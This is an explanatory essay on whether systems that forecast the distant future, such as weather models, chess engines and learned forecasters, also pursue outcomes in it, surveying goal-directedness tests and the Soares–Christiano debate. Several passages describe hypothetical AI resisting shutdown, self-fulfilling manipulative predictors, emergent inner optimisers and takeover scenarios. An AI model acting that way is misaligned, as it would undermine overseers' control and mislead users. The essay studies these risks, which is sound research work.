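# Systems That Model the Long-Term Future Without Pursuing Outcomes in It

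## The argument from systems that look far ahead

Some computer systems calculate events well beyond the present but don't appear to want anything about the distant future. A weather model computes the state of the atmosphere days in advance, and a chess engine works through positions many moves deep. Before setting a valve or turning a wheel, a model-predictive controller calculates how a chemical plant or vehicle will respond over a stretch of time. A forecasting model estimates the probability of an event such as a recession.

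Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, disagree about whether a machine able to foresee distant events in detail would also have aims about them. Some expect that it would, and that it might resist people who stood in the way. Others hold that a machine can have foresight without such aims, and they cite existing machines that do.

The dispute requires a definition of having aims that does not depend on feelings. A system pursues an outcome when it selects its outputs because it calculates that they would bring that outcome about. A predictor produces a statement or a probability about the world without comparing the effects of different outputs.

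### The argument in four steps

1. Some existing system models the distant future.
2. That system pursues no outcome in the distant future.
3. Therefore modelling the distant future does not entail pursuing outcomes in it.
4. Therefore people could build a general, learned system that models the distant future and pursues no outcome in it.

Steps 1 and 2 establish that a real system models the far future without pursuing outcomes in it, so the combination is possible. Step 3 follows, because one counterexample is enough to show that not every far-sighted modeller is a far-sighted pursuer of outcomes. Step 4 requires a system that is also general and whose procedure came out of training. It could be false even though step 3 is true, because every system with those two properties as well as foresight might turn out to pursue distant outcomes. Similarly, a glider shows that heavier-than-air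 flight does not require an engine, but not that an aircraft without one could carry three hundred people from Madrid to Lima, since the added demands may require an engine.

In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero, a laboratory that is trying to build a predictor without goals, treat steps 3 and 4 separately. They support step 3 with the example of a simulator based on the laws of nature, which predicts without having preferences. They then ask whether people can build another such predictor, and answer with a design and a training method. Step 4 therefore depends on whether the design works.

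Eric Drexler comes closer to joining the steps in *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026. He argues that the burden of proof is lopsided, because people who expect dangerous autonomy from every sufficiently capable AI make a universal claim, while their critics need only show that some architectures avoid it. His logic is sound, but the example has to be a capable system, and a weather model is not one in the relevant sense. His support for step 4 comes mostly from a different observation, that developers select AI systems for how well they do tasks, whereas evolution selected animals for survival. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) had already offered a second support. A predictive model can be a fixed function that maps a present state to a predicted state, or a state and an action to a predicted result, and it remains a function as more knowledge and better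 reasoning improve it. *FAQ*, an online dialogue about "goal agnostic" systems (roughly, systems with no standing preferences about the outside world), expresses a related hope, with about 70 percent confidence, that designs of roughly this kind can yield strongly superhuman ability in a usable form and that industry will tend towards them. This is an engineering forecast that existing simulators cannot prove.

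Opponents of step 4 tend to argue from what solving hard problems requires. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) treats agency as a core element of how AI systems can become more intelligent, because agency gave living organisms their advantages in learning and problem-solving. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, claims in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that a system that reaches distant targets in a large and surprising world must keep steering back towards them whenever something goes wrong, and that this steering, seen from outside, is what wanting amounts to. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied under the post that a system could be good at finding the action that maximises X without wanting X. His test is whether the same system would switch to Y as soon as somebody asked about Y.

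A weather model is not a counterexample to Soares's claim, however far ahead it computes, because the claim is about getting things done and the model only makes forecasts. A counterexample would have to achieve difficult results in an open world, and step 4 is about systems of that kind.

### Terms from machine learning

Programmers write some of these systems by hand and train others. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, to lower a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the true value. The training program computes the loss on a batch of examples, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce it, makes those changes and repeats the process, often many thousands of times. Developers first train a language model this way to predict the next piece of a text.

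Reinforcement learning trains a system on rewards instead of true values. The system acts, for example in a game or a conversation, and a rule or a person scores the result. Training then makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Because a reward may arrive long after the action that led to it, the usual method credits each action with a sum of later rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps later counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call such training myopic.

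A world model is the part of a system that takes the present state, and an action if the system acts, and returns the next state or a probability for each possible next state. A rollout reaches distant times by running a one-step model repeatedly on its own output, so forty six-hour steps make a ten-day weather forecast. The AI company Conjecture describes text generation the same way. A language model predicts, someone samples from the prediction and adds the result to the text, and the model predicts again. Conjecture's essay also points out that one rule of physics can simulate a goal-directed animal, an animal with quite different goals, or a rock. The rule itself has none of the animals' goals.

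Search compares possible futures to choose an action, while a rollout on its own only computes what would follow. A search program runs its world model forward under several possible actions, stops at some depth, scores each state it has reached with an evaluation function, and picks the action whose branch scores best. In a two-player game, it assumes that the opponent will reply strongly.

The Brier score grades a probability forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability p and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q. Forecasters therefore do best under this score by forecasting honestly, as long as the announced p does not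 affect q.

### Three quantities behind the word "far-sighted"

Arguments about far-sighted machines often confuse three quantities. One is the modelling horizon, which is how far ahead a system predicts. Meteorologists have greatly extended theirs, and five-day weather forecasts have become as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980, according to the American Economic Association's *How valuable are long-run predictions?* A weather model that consists of physical equations had no objective that could have extended further into the future as its forecasts improved.

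The objective horizon is how far into the future people count outcomes when they score a system's choices or its training. It can be short even when somebody involved looks far ahead. On AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety research, David Lindner described a method that trains an AI system myopically, with immediate rewards based on feedback from a judge, such as a human, who looks ahead and approves plans that seem good and that humans understand.

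*General agents need world models* proves that an agent must have learned a model of its environment if it can reach a large set of goals while staying within a fixed margin of the best possible performance. An algorithm can recover an approximation of how the environment changes from state to state using only the agent's behaviour, and the approximation improves as the agent gets better or its goals more complex. The proof does not show that a system with a world model must have goals, so it does not rule out far-sighted modellers without them.

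Coverage, the third quantity, is how much of the world the model includes. The states and possible actions in chess don't include the computer running the engine or the people around it, so an engine can look forty half-moves ahead and still model only the board and the rules.

| System | Modelling horizon | Objective horizon | Coverage | Chooses among actions? | Can its output affect what it models? |
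|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | Days to about two weeks | None if physics-based; hours to days of forecast error if trained | Atmosphere, often with ocean and land surface | No | Barely |
| Game engine | Dozens of half-moves | End of the game | Board and rules | Yes | Yes, every move does |
| Model-predictive controller | Seconds to hours, in most uses | The same window, often with a value for its last state | One machine or plant | Yes | Yes, by design |
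| Forecasting model | Weeks to years | Date on which the answer is known | The variables in its data; very wide for a language model | No | Often, once people read it |

The rows support step 2 for different reasons, and some support it only in part. The weather model does not compare actions. The forecasting model has a long objective horizon, since its score may depend on events years away, but the score does not favor either outcome. A 90 percent forecast of a recession that happens and a 10 percent forecast of one that does not both score 0.01. Scoring a system on distant events is therefore not enough to make it pursue them.

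Game engines and controllers do select actions by their computed results. Step 2 holds for them only in the sense that those results lie within a small world or a short time window, and writers also cite chess engines for the opposite conclusion. The two designs are closely related, and *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout* (2024) reports a chess program that wraps a model-predictive control scheme around existing engines without modifying them. Whether an engine's preference for checkmate counts as a goal in the worrying sense depends on the definition, and researchers have proposed formal tests for such goals.

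No system in the table has all four properties: wide coverage, a long modelling horizon, no choice among actions, and output that doesn't affect what it models. The weather model lacks wide coverage. The forecasting model is the only one with wide coverage, but its output changes what it describes.

### Four obstacles to carrying the cases over

A general, learned system might not share the properties that let these narrow systems model the long-term future without pursuing outcomes in it. Four differences between the narrow systems and a general one make it hard to infer that it would.

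1. The model is no longer closed. A chess engine has no variable for its power switch, so no line of play can run through it. The text on which developers train a general model describes computers, the companies that own them and the AI systems that run on them. Strategies that involve those things become something the model can represent.

2. Outputs feed back. An oracle, in AI safety, is a system that only answers questions. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, note that its answers can still manipulate the world, and that scoring it on accuracy matters for this reason. The notation in *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* shows where the trouble enters. Once people deploy a predictor m, new data come from a distribution P_m that depends on m. If training scores each candidate on the data that the candidate itself would produce, it can lower its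 loss by describing the world better or by making the world easier to describe.

3. The system must model itself. A weather model contains no forecasters. A general predictor that many people consult would have to include its own influence in any forecast of, say, next year's economy. Fornasiere and colleagues set out the dilemma: an estimator that ignores its influence risks systematic error, and one that takes it into account may have an incentive to pick the answers that make themselves come true.

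4. The procedure is learned and not written down. An engineer can read the code of a hand-written search or a physics-based weather model and find each place where it compares results, or confirm that there is none. Training leaves behind a large set of numbers with no such commentary. Among the objections that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to answer is that an inner optimiser could emerge, a search process inside the trained network whose aims the training objective never rewarded. The discussion in *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* gives a reason to expect one: very hard problems favour general methods, and reasoning from consequences is more general than a stock of heuristics.

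The four obstacles do not all apply to every system. The fourth applies to a trained weather model, but hardly any of the others do. The second applies to a central bank's published inflation forecast even if economists wrote every equation in the model by hand. All four apply to a language model that answers questions for millions of people.

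## How to tell whether a system pursues an outcome

Animals, companies and trained networks have no readable code that shows whether they select outputs for their expected results. An observer has to infer this from behaviour or from partial evidence about the system's internals. Researchers have proposed several tests, but these give conflicting results for some of the systems in this debate, including weather models.

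### Changing what an output does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would stay the same size if somebody widened the pipe.

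*Discovering Agents* illustrates the idea with a mouse in a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and heads left or right. Because the floor is icy, it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so heading right wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left wins it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials, the two probabilities of winning swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese starts heading left.

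A change in behaviour is not enough to show that a system pursues an outcome, since a puddle also changes with the weather. The experimenter therefore repeats the trials with the mouse's moves no longer affecting what happens next. If the mouse now ignores changes in the ice and the cheese, it had been responding to them because of what its moves would achieve. To separate ends from means, the experimenter then makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse stops responding to the ice, so its position mattered to it only as a way to get the cheese.

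Whether a simple machine counts as an agent depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known that the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems produced by reinforcement learning the same way, since the training process adapts but the resulting policy, whose parameters are frozen, does not.

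### If announcing rain caused rain

If the atmosphere changed so that rain fell exactly when the official forecast put its chance at 50 percent or more, a weather model with fixed parameters would still compute the same forecasts from the same pressure and humidity. It would fail the intervention test, so it is not an agent.

Now suppose the meteorologists retrain the model every month on what happened. Rain followed every 70 percent forecast, and every day with a 30 percent forecast stayed dry. Each of these forecasts had a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better, while forecasts of 100 and 0 percent, respectively, would have scored 0. Training therefore pushes the forecasts towards 100 and 0 percent. The forecasts have changed because their effects changed, so the model together with its retraining passes the test. On this account, the agent is the training process with the model inside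 it, not the model alone.

One of Kenton and colleagues' examples helps to show what this agent aims at. In some reinforcement learning systems, a component called the critic predicts the reward that each action will bring. Their procedure classes the critic as an agent whose objective is to minimize the squared difference between its prediction and the reward. A weather model in training has the same structure, so its training counts as an agent that aims at accuracy even in the ordinary world, where forecasts don't affect the weather. When announcements cause rain, a causal path runs from the forecast through the rain to the error, and rain can become a means to accuracy.

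The answer also depends on which variables the observer lists. If the list omits the true objective, the procedure labels the variables that directly cause it as objectives instead. An observer who recorded forecasts and rainfall but not forecast error would conclude that the system was pursuing rain.

Kenton and colleagues found a similar problem in a proposal for recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online. The proposal was to score the system on the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of on real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. But if developers build the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to content changes the predicted clicks, which in turn changes what the system recommends. By the intervention test, such a system influences people in a goal-directed way.

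The test is broad enough that the monthly retraining passes it, even though the retraining only moves the stated numbers towards what happened and never compares the rainfall that two different announcements would produce. Consequence-invariant training, in which no update depends on what the deployed outputs cause, would prevent a system from passing this way. So would freezing the parameters, but a frozen system might still pass if it can take in new information. Kenton and colleagues point out that humans reliably pass because one can tell them in plain language that the consequences of their actions have changed. One can tell a frozen language model the same thing in its prompt, and its answers may then change without any retraining. A weather model has no input for such information.

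### Predicting behaviour from a goal

Another family of tests comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He distinguished between two ways of predicting a system. An observer taking the physical stance works from the system's physical make-up, while one taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. As Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera summarise in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), this implies that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, and one can only ask how well that description models it.

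Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by a function that it maximises. An observer starts with even odds, computes how probable the observed behaviour is under a weighted mixture of all devices (M_d) and under a weighted mixture of all agents (M_g), and applies Bayes' rule:

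P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

In one set of experiments, a triangle moves around a small grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, it follows a rule that picks each move from the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, which allows about 10¹⁴ rules. If the triangle is an agent, it heads for one of the four balloons. Some paths, such as one that follows the walls, fit a device better, and others fit an agent better.

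Their informal examples bear more directly on forecasting. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path better than the assumption that it wants to reach the ground, because that assumption doesn't explain the path's curve. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the goal of winning at Go describes it briefly, even when it runs without any search. By the same reasoning, a weather model built from equations resembles the stone, while a trained one resembles the Go network, because "forecast tomorrow's weather accurately" is a much shorter description than its parameters. The test may therefore assign the trained model a goal, but that goal is accuracy, which doesn't include a preference for any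 kind of weather.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the odds with a score that needs a named target. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision among k possible actions,

MEG = max over β of E[ log p_β(action | observation) − log(1/k) ]

Here p_β is the behaviour expected of a system that aims at the target with competence β and is otherwise as random as possible. At β = 0 the system acts at random, and at β = ∞ it always takes the best action. The score measures how much better the best of these models predicts the real behaviour than random guessing does.

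If a mouse moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best-fitting model does too, and its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random between the two directions gives log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so does a mouse that always avoids it, because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, in either direction.

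MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero towards anything its decisions cannot affect. A program that always announces the likelier of "rain" and "dry" therefore scores zero towards rain if its announcements don't affect the weather, though it scores 0.69 towards being right. If the same program's announcements cause the weather in a town where the evidence points to rain on 80 percent of days, it will announce rain on 80 percent of days and rain will follow each time. It will then score 0.19 towards rain, although it has no more preference for rain than before. A score based only on observed behaviour can't show whether the program announces rain because it prefers rain or because the evidence points to it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like Kenton's might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

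Another of their theorems implies that if a system's decisions can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, its score towards tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score towards next week's. An investigator therefore need not wait years for evidence of a long-term aim, because the aim would already show up in the system's score towards nearer states. However, a high score towards tomorrow's state does not imply any aim beyond it.

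MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff, where wind sometimes blows the moving system off course. As they mixed more random moves into a good policy, its score fell towards zero. When they made the task easier by enlarging the goal area from one square to three, the best policy's score for pursuing the official reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8, since success at an easy task is weaker evidence of aiming. When their algorithm instead searched for whatever goal fitted best, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy kept going to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted that well. These were small experiments, and the researchers warn that the computation may be intractable for large systems.

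### How much depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems with such measures that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their strongest objection is that the same behaviour can fit both specific and general goals. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its runs in one maze fit all three. Each extra condition on the goal creates another candidate, and the observer has to choose among them. MacDermott and colleagues concede a related problem with their own measure. Any system that acts without randomness gets the maximum score when its own actions are treated as the goal, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. The measure could also miss an aim at something nobody thought to test.

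Other objections are weaker. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a maze without cheese, where random wandering is as good as any other strategy, and infer that the definition makes every mouse goal-directed towards cheese it can't obtain. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, the MEG score in that case is zero, which is sensible for behaviour that gives no evidence either way. Their objection about two mice competing for one piece of cheese is stronger, because each mouse's best move depends on the other's and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

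Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system does not remove the difficulty of telling whether it has a goal, because very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. Xu and Rivera had tried to detect goal-directedness from a network's internals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two synthetic classification tasks, then trained a second classifier to tell from the raw parameters which task each network had learned, and it did no better than chance. But the networks were tiny and sorted data points without acting in any environment, so the result is weak evidence about systems that plan. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural and internal evidence, on the grounds that a system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and that a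 system with harmful aims may behave well when doing so serves them.

Mathematical work on Dennett's idea gives some support to the critique. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) recommends studying thermostats as if they were agents, even if sceptics are right that they lack some important property. Its sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), holds that one can generally interpret a system as an agent in many ways, and questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle. The intervention test has a similar problem. MacDermott and colleagues show that Kenton's procedure finds an agent in one drawing of the mouse example and none in another, although both represent essentially the same situation.

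Once two people agree on which system they mean and which change they will make to the world, whether the system's outputs shift is a fact that does not depend on the observer. The retrained weather model's forecasts shift, while the frozen model's do not. Observers will still disagree about which goal to name, so an unqualified claim that a system "has no goals" is hard to assess. A claim that its outputs would not adapt to a stated change is much easier to check.

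Some formal definitions also distinguish modelling from pursuing an outcome. Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo, in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), count a system as an agent if an observer can consistently interpret its physical dynamics as those of a rational agent with beliefs and goals. A system that only updates its beliefs on evidence does not qualify, because the definition also requires goals.

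### Reaching the same result despite obstacles

Nate Soares uses a purely behavioural test for wanting, under which an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Nobody says a blender wants apples, but people would have reason to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and found a socket.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay by a sceptic about such scenarios, breaks this sense into internal coherence, where behaviour tends towards one end, and behavioural flexibility, where the system can get round obstacles to that end. Researchers train a rat to walk three steps to a lever and press it, then start it six steps away. Someone who expects the rat to walk all six steps, rather than stop after three and paw the air, is treating it as having a goal. The rat has both properties. A cactus has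 internal coherence, because its spines serve its survival, but little flexibility, because it grows them even in a greenhouse where nothing eats it.

Soares thinks that succeeding at long tasks and wanting, in this sense, are nearly the same thing, almost by definition. A plan with a branch for every possible surprise would be too big to write, so whatever completes a long project has to revise its plan as it goes, and by wanting he means returning to the same target each time. He adds that the target need not be the one that developers trained for. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but the humans it produced wanted good meals and admiring friends, and eventually invented birth control. A persistent system with the wrong target could treat people who tried to switch it off as an obstacle.

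Paul Christiano objects that the argument uses "wanting" in two senses. A system that switches from X to Y on request wants X only in a sense that a user can change with a new prompt. He sees the danger in aims that people can neither control nor test for, and skill at long tasks does not show that a system has them. Another commenter saw no reason why surprises should change this, because the user can ask again for the best next action after each one. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes a similar gap. It predicts that future AI systems will be coherent and flexible, in that they will work around obstacles to help a user. The takeover scenarios also need systems to form preferences that hold regardless of context and extend beyond the current training episode, and to plan towards them.

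Another reply is that a system can reach long-run goals even though none of its working parts wants them. Companies do this routinely, and so could a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out and reports the result. But the program as a whole would keep returning to its target, so by Soares's standard it would want that target. One commenter added that developers would be under pressure to give such a program more freedom to act, because it could then handle harder problems. The reply does show that the language model inside need not want the target, which matters for safety if people can inspect the program and replace its target.

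Weather models fall outside the argument because they only forecast. Some commenters made a similar case for a general system that only answers questions. If its training data are fixed in advance, it can't influence them to serve an aim, so these commenters saw no reason for training to produce steering. Others replied that answering a question can involve solving a steering problem. A system that designs a working fusion plant has to anticipate what would go wrong and plan around it, and it might do so by running something like an agent's search internally. Soares's test is based on behaviour in the world, so it would not detect this search when the system's only visible act is to give an answer. The two sides disagree about what answering hard questions requires, and weather models can't settle this because they don't have to answer such questions.

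### From agent to model, and not back

*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that a sufficiently general agent must have learned a world model. It defines an agent as a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes a goal and the present state and returns an action. The proof recovers the model from the policy's actions.

An agent's actions can reveal probabilities. Suppose a robot must choose between making a sticky door open on more than six of its next ten pushes and making it open on six or fewer. If a competent robot chooses "more than six", its choice implies that each push has roughly a 0.6 or higher chance of opening the door. Offering the choice again with other thresholds narrows the estimate. In the theorem, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agent can handle, so goals four times as deep halve the error.

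The paper compares its result with two familiar problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. The theorem derives a world model from a policy and a goal. None of the three obtains a goal from a world model alone, and a mouse that seeks the cheese could use the same model of a maze as one that avoids it.

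The agents in the theorem also receive their goals from outside. A policy that pursued whichever goal someone requested would satisfy the theorem's conditions, and Christiano describes this kind of system. The theorem allows agents to have standing goals of their own but doesn't require it.

The original proof assumed that the agent sees the full state of its environment and acts without randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a model of their environment. The broader theorem still does not apply to a weather model, which takes no goals and performs no actions.

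## Weather models, physics-based and machine-learned

A weather model takes numbers describing the current atmosphere and computes numbers describing its later state. Forecasters have used hand-written physics equations for this since the 1950s, and in the 2020s researchers began training neural networks on past weather to do it. The learned models are the stronger test of whether a system can predict the future without having goals, because they learn their procedure in training, as a general AI system would.

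### Stepping forward with equations

The state of a physics-based model is the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure in each box of air on a three-dimensional grid. *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay, 2026) uses JAX-GCM, a small model with 96 by 48 columns of air and eight levels in each column, or about 37,000 boxes.

The equations give the rate at which each number is changing. Air accelerates from high pressure towards low pressure, the Earth's rotation deflects it, compression warms it, and the total mass of air stays the same. Meteorologists call the simplified equations for the whole globe the primitive equations. The program multiplies each rate by a short time step and adds the result to the old value. If a place is at 15.0 °C and the wind is warming it by 0.4 °C an hour, a 30-minute step gives 15.2 °C.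 The program then recalculates all the rates from the new state, and 480 such steps make a ten-day forecast. Clouds are smaller than a box, so extra formulas estimate their average effect.

Nowhere does the program compare two possible futures and keep the better one.

### Learning the step from past weather

GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, replaces the equations with a learned step. It was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather known as a reanalysis. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made ERA5 by combining old observations with short runs of a physics-based model, which fill the gaps between instruments. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) describes a small version of GraphCast with 36.7 million parameters, trained on about 54,000 six-hourly snapshots from 1979 to 2015.

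The network takes two snapshots six hours apart and returns the next one. At each point of a one-degree grid, a snapshot holds six quantities, such as temperature and wind, at 13 heights, together with four surface quantities and the rainfall of the past six hours. That makes 83 numbers per point and about 5.4 million in all. During training, the program might feed in the weather at 6 a.m. and noon on a day in 1987, compare the network's output with ERA5's record for 6 p.m., and adjust the parameters to reduce the difference. The loss is a weighted squared error:

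L = average over grid points i of Σⱼ aᵢ wⱼ sⱼ (x̂ᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²

Here x̂ is the forecast, x is the value in ERA5, a is the area of the grid cell, w is the weight the developers give to each height, and s is a scaling that makes errors in pressure, temperature and the other variables comparable. These factors set how much each error counts, and none of them favors warm weather over cold. If the temperature was 20 °C, forecasts of 18 °C and 22 °C both have a squared error of 4 before weighting, and a forecast of 20 °C has an error of 0. If the temperature was 35 °C, a forecast of 35 °C also has an error of 0.

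In practice some weather is easier to forecast than other weather, so the loss tends to be lower on calm days than on stormy ones. Training could exploit this only if the forecasts affected the weather. For a single value and a single parameter θ, the full derivative of the squared error is

dL/dθ = 2(x̂ − x) × (dx̂/dθ − dx/dθ)

The last term measures how the weather itself would change with the parameter. It is zero because changing the parameters cannot change the weather in 1987, so training can lower the loss only by moving the forecast towards the record.

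When the weather is uncertain, a squared-error loss favours forecasts near the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a town will get either 0 or 20 mm of rain, with equal probability. A forecast of 10 mm has an expected squared error of 100, while a forecast of either 0 or 20 mm has an expected squared error of 200. Networks trained with this loss therefore tend to blur storms at longer range. The milder forecasts score better because their expected error is lower, whether or not people like storms.

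### Training over several steps

Small errors accumulate over the forty steps of a ten-day rollout, because the network learned from reanalysis snapshots but then receives its own slightly wrong forecasts as input. Developers reduce this problem by fine-tuning the network on the sum of its errors over several consecutive steps.

This lengthens the objective horizon. If the training program traces the error on day five back through the whole chain, it may change the forecast for day one to improve the forecast for day five. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) prevents this in a model that forecasts weekly conditions up to six weeks ahead. The network still runs on its own output, but the program treats each output as a fixed input to the next step, so training does not adjust the week-five state to reduce the error in week six. Aurora, a Microsoft weather model, uses the same technique. With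 or without it, the score measures how well the forecast matches the record.

Unlike GraphCast, S2S-JEPA is trained to predict a compressed description of the future week, produced by a network called an encoder. This matters for goals because, if training could adjust the description as freely as the forecast, the system could reach a perfect score by describing every week identically, a failure researchers call collapse. To prevent this, Dong and Mengaldo take their targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which receives no corrections from the loss, and later freeze the copy. In early experiments that trained on rollouts from the start, the descriptions still collapsed rapidly. The collapse required no planning, since ordinary training lowers the loss in any available way, including by making the target easier. Training can't make GraphCast's target easier because that target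 is a finished archive.

### Forecasting a day and reproducing a climate

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is no better than a guess based on the season. Vonich and Hakim trace the usual limit of about two weeks to a 1966 study by Charney and colleagues, in which errors doubled every five days. At that rate, an error that starts at one-eighth of the usual difference between two unrelated days grows to equal that difference after three doublings, or fifteen days. Better models and averages over many forecasts extend the limit somewhat.

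Weekly averages remain faintly predictable for longer. Dong and Mengaldo measured the correlation between forecast and observed weekly land temperatures, where 1 is perfect. For the third week ahead, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of 101 slightly different runs, scored 0.35 and S2S-JEPA scored 0.29. For the sixth week, the ensemble scored 0.18 and S2S-JEPA scored 0.23.

Weather models can forecast individual days at most a few weeks ahead. Over years and centuries, they model what tends to happen. A climate simulation cannot give the temperature in Madrid on a particular day in two years' time, but it may get the average July temperature and the frequency of heatwaves right, because the height of the sun and the temperature of the sea keep the weather within a familiar range.

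The long simulations are still relevant to goals despite this distinction. A system could pursue a distant outcome using only statistics, as a company does when it insures houses against floods whose dates it cannot predict. A model of how today's actions would change the next decade's climate would be enough.

### Two years on their own output

Most learned weather models were not tested beyond two weeks during development, so their behaviour over longer periods was unclear. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models two years forward from the weather of 1 January 2021, in 2,920 steps of six hours.

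A model counted as blowing up from the first 30-day window in which its highest or lowest value anywhere on Earth grew exponentially. It counted as losing its seasons when its planet-sized weather patterns stayed far outside their usual range for 45 days. The table gives the results for air temperature two metres above the ground.

| Model | Parameters | Days until blow-up | Days until loss of seasons |
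|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 1.3 billion | none in 730 | none in 730 |
| SFNO | 289 million | none in 730 | none in 730 |
| DLESyM | 3.5 million | none in 730 | none in 730 |
| Pangu-Weather | 256 million | none in 730 | 181 |
| FuXi | 4.7 billion | 431 | 185 |
| GraphCast | 36.7 million | 360 | 228 |
| GenCast | 57 million | 76 | 96 |
| AIFS | 253 million | 41 | 599 |
| FourCastNet | 75 million | 8 | 60 |

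Size does not explain the differences, since the largest model blew up and the smallest did not. Some models also look more stable if judged by temperature alone. FuXi's near-surface wind, for example, blew up after 10 days. AIFS kept its seasonal cycle long after its temperatures had blown up because blow-up begins in small areas, which barely affect planet-sized patterns. Even Aurora and SFNO, the two most reliable large models, lost the normal seasonal pattern of humidity high in the atmosphere after about a year in repeat runs.

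The unstable models add a little spurious fine detail at each step, which the next step amplifies, while the stable large models smooth it away. Lehmann and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the starting weather, and Aurora and SFNO returned to realistic conditions. Aurora did so within about 50 steps even when started from a picture of a cat. Starting it several times from pure noise produced different weather each time. It also did not replay its training data, because over a year-long run its states were no closer to their nearest match in the archive than to the second-nearest.

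In another experiment, Lehmann and colleagues gave Aurora and AIFS, which take the date as an input, the weather of 1 January with the date of 1 June. The forecasts left the winter course within days and settled into the same seasonal cycle as a run started in June. When they held the date constant, the forecasts drifted to a state without seasons.

Aurora reached its seasonal cycle from January weather, from noise and from a cat, which could look like a goal under Nate Soares's behavioural test for wanting. But the cycle occurred only in Aurora's own outputs, and Aurora did nothing to the atmosphere. Reaching the same state from different starting points also doesn't require a goal, since a marble released anywhere on the rim of a bowl settles at the bottom. The intervention test is clearer, and Aurora fails it, as does any weather model with fixed parameters. The person who supplies the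 date decides which season the simulation moves towards.

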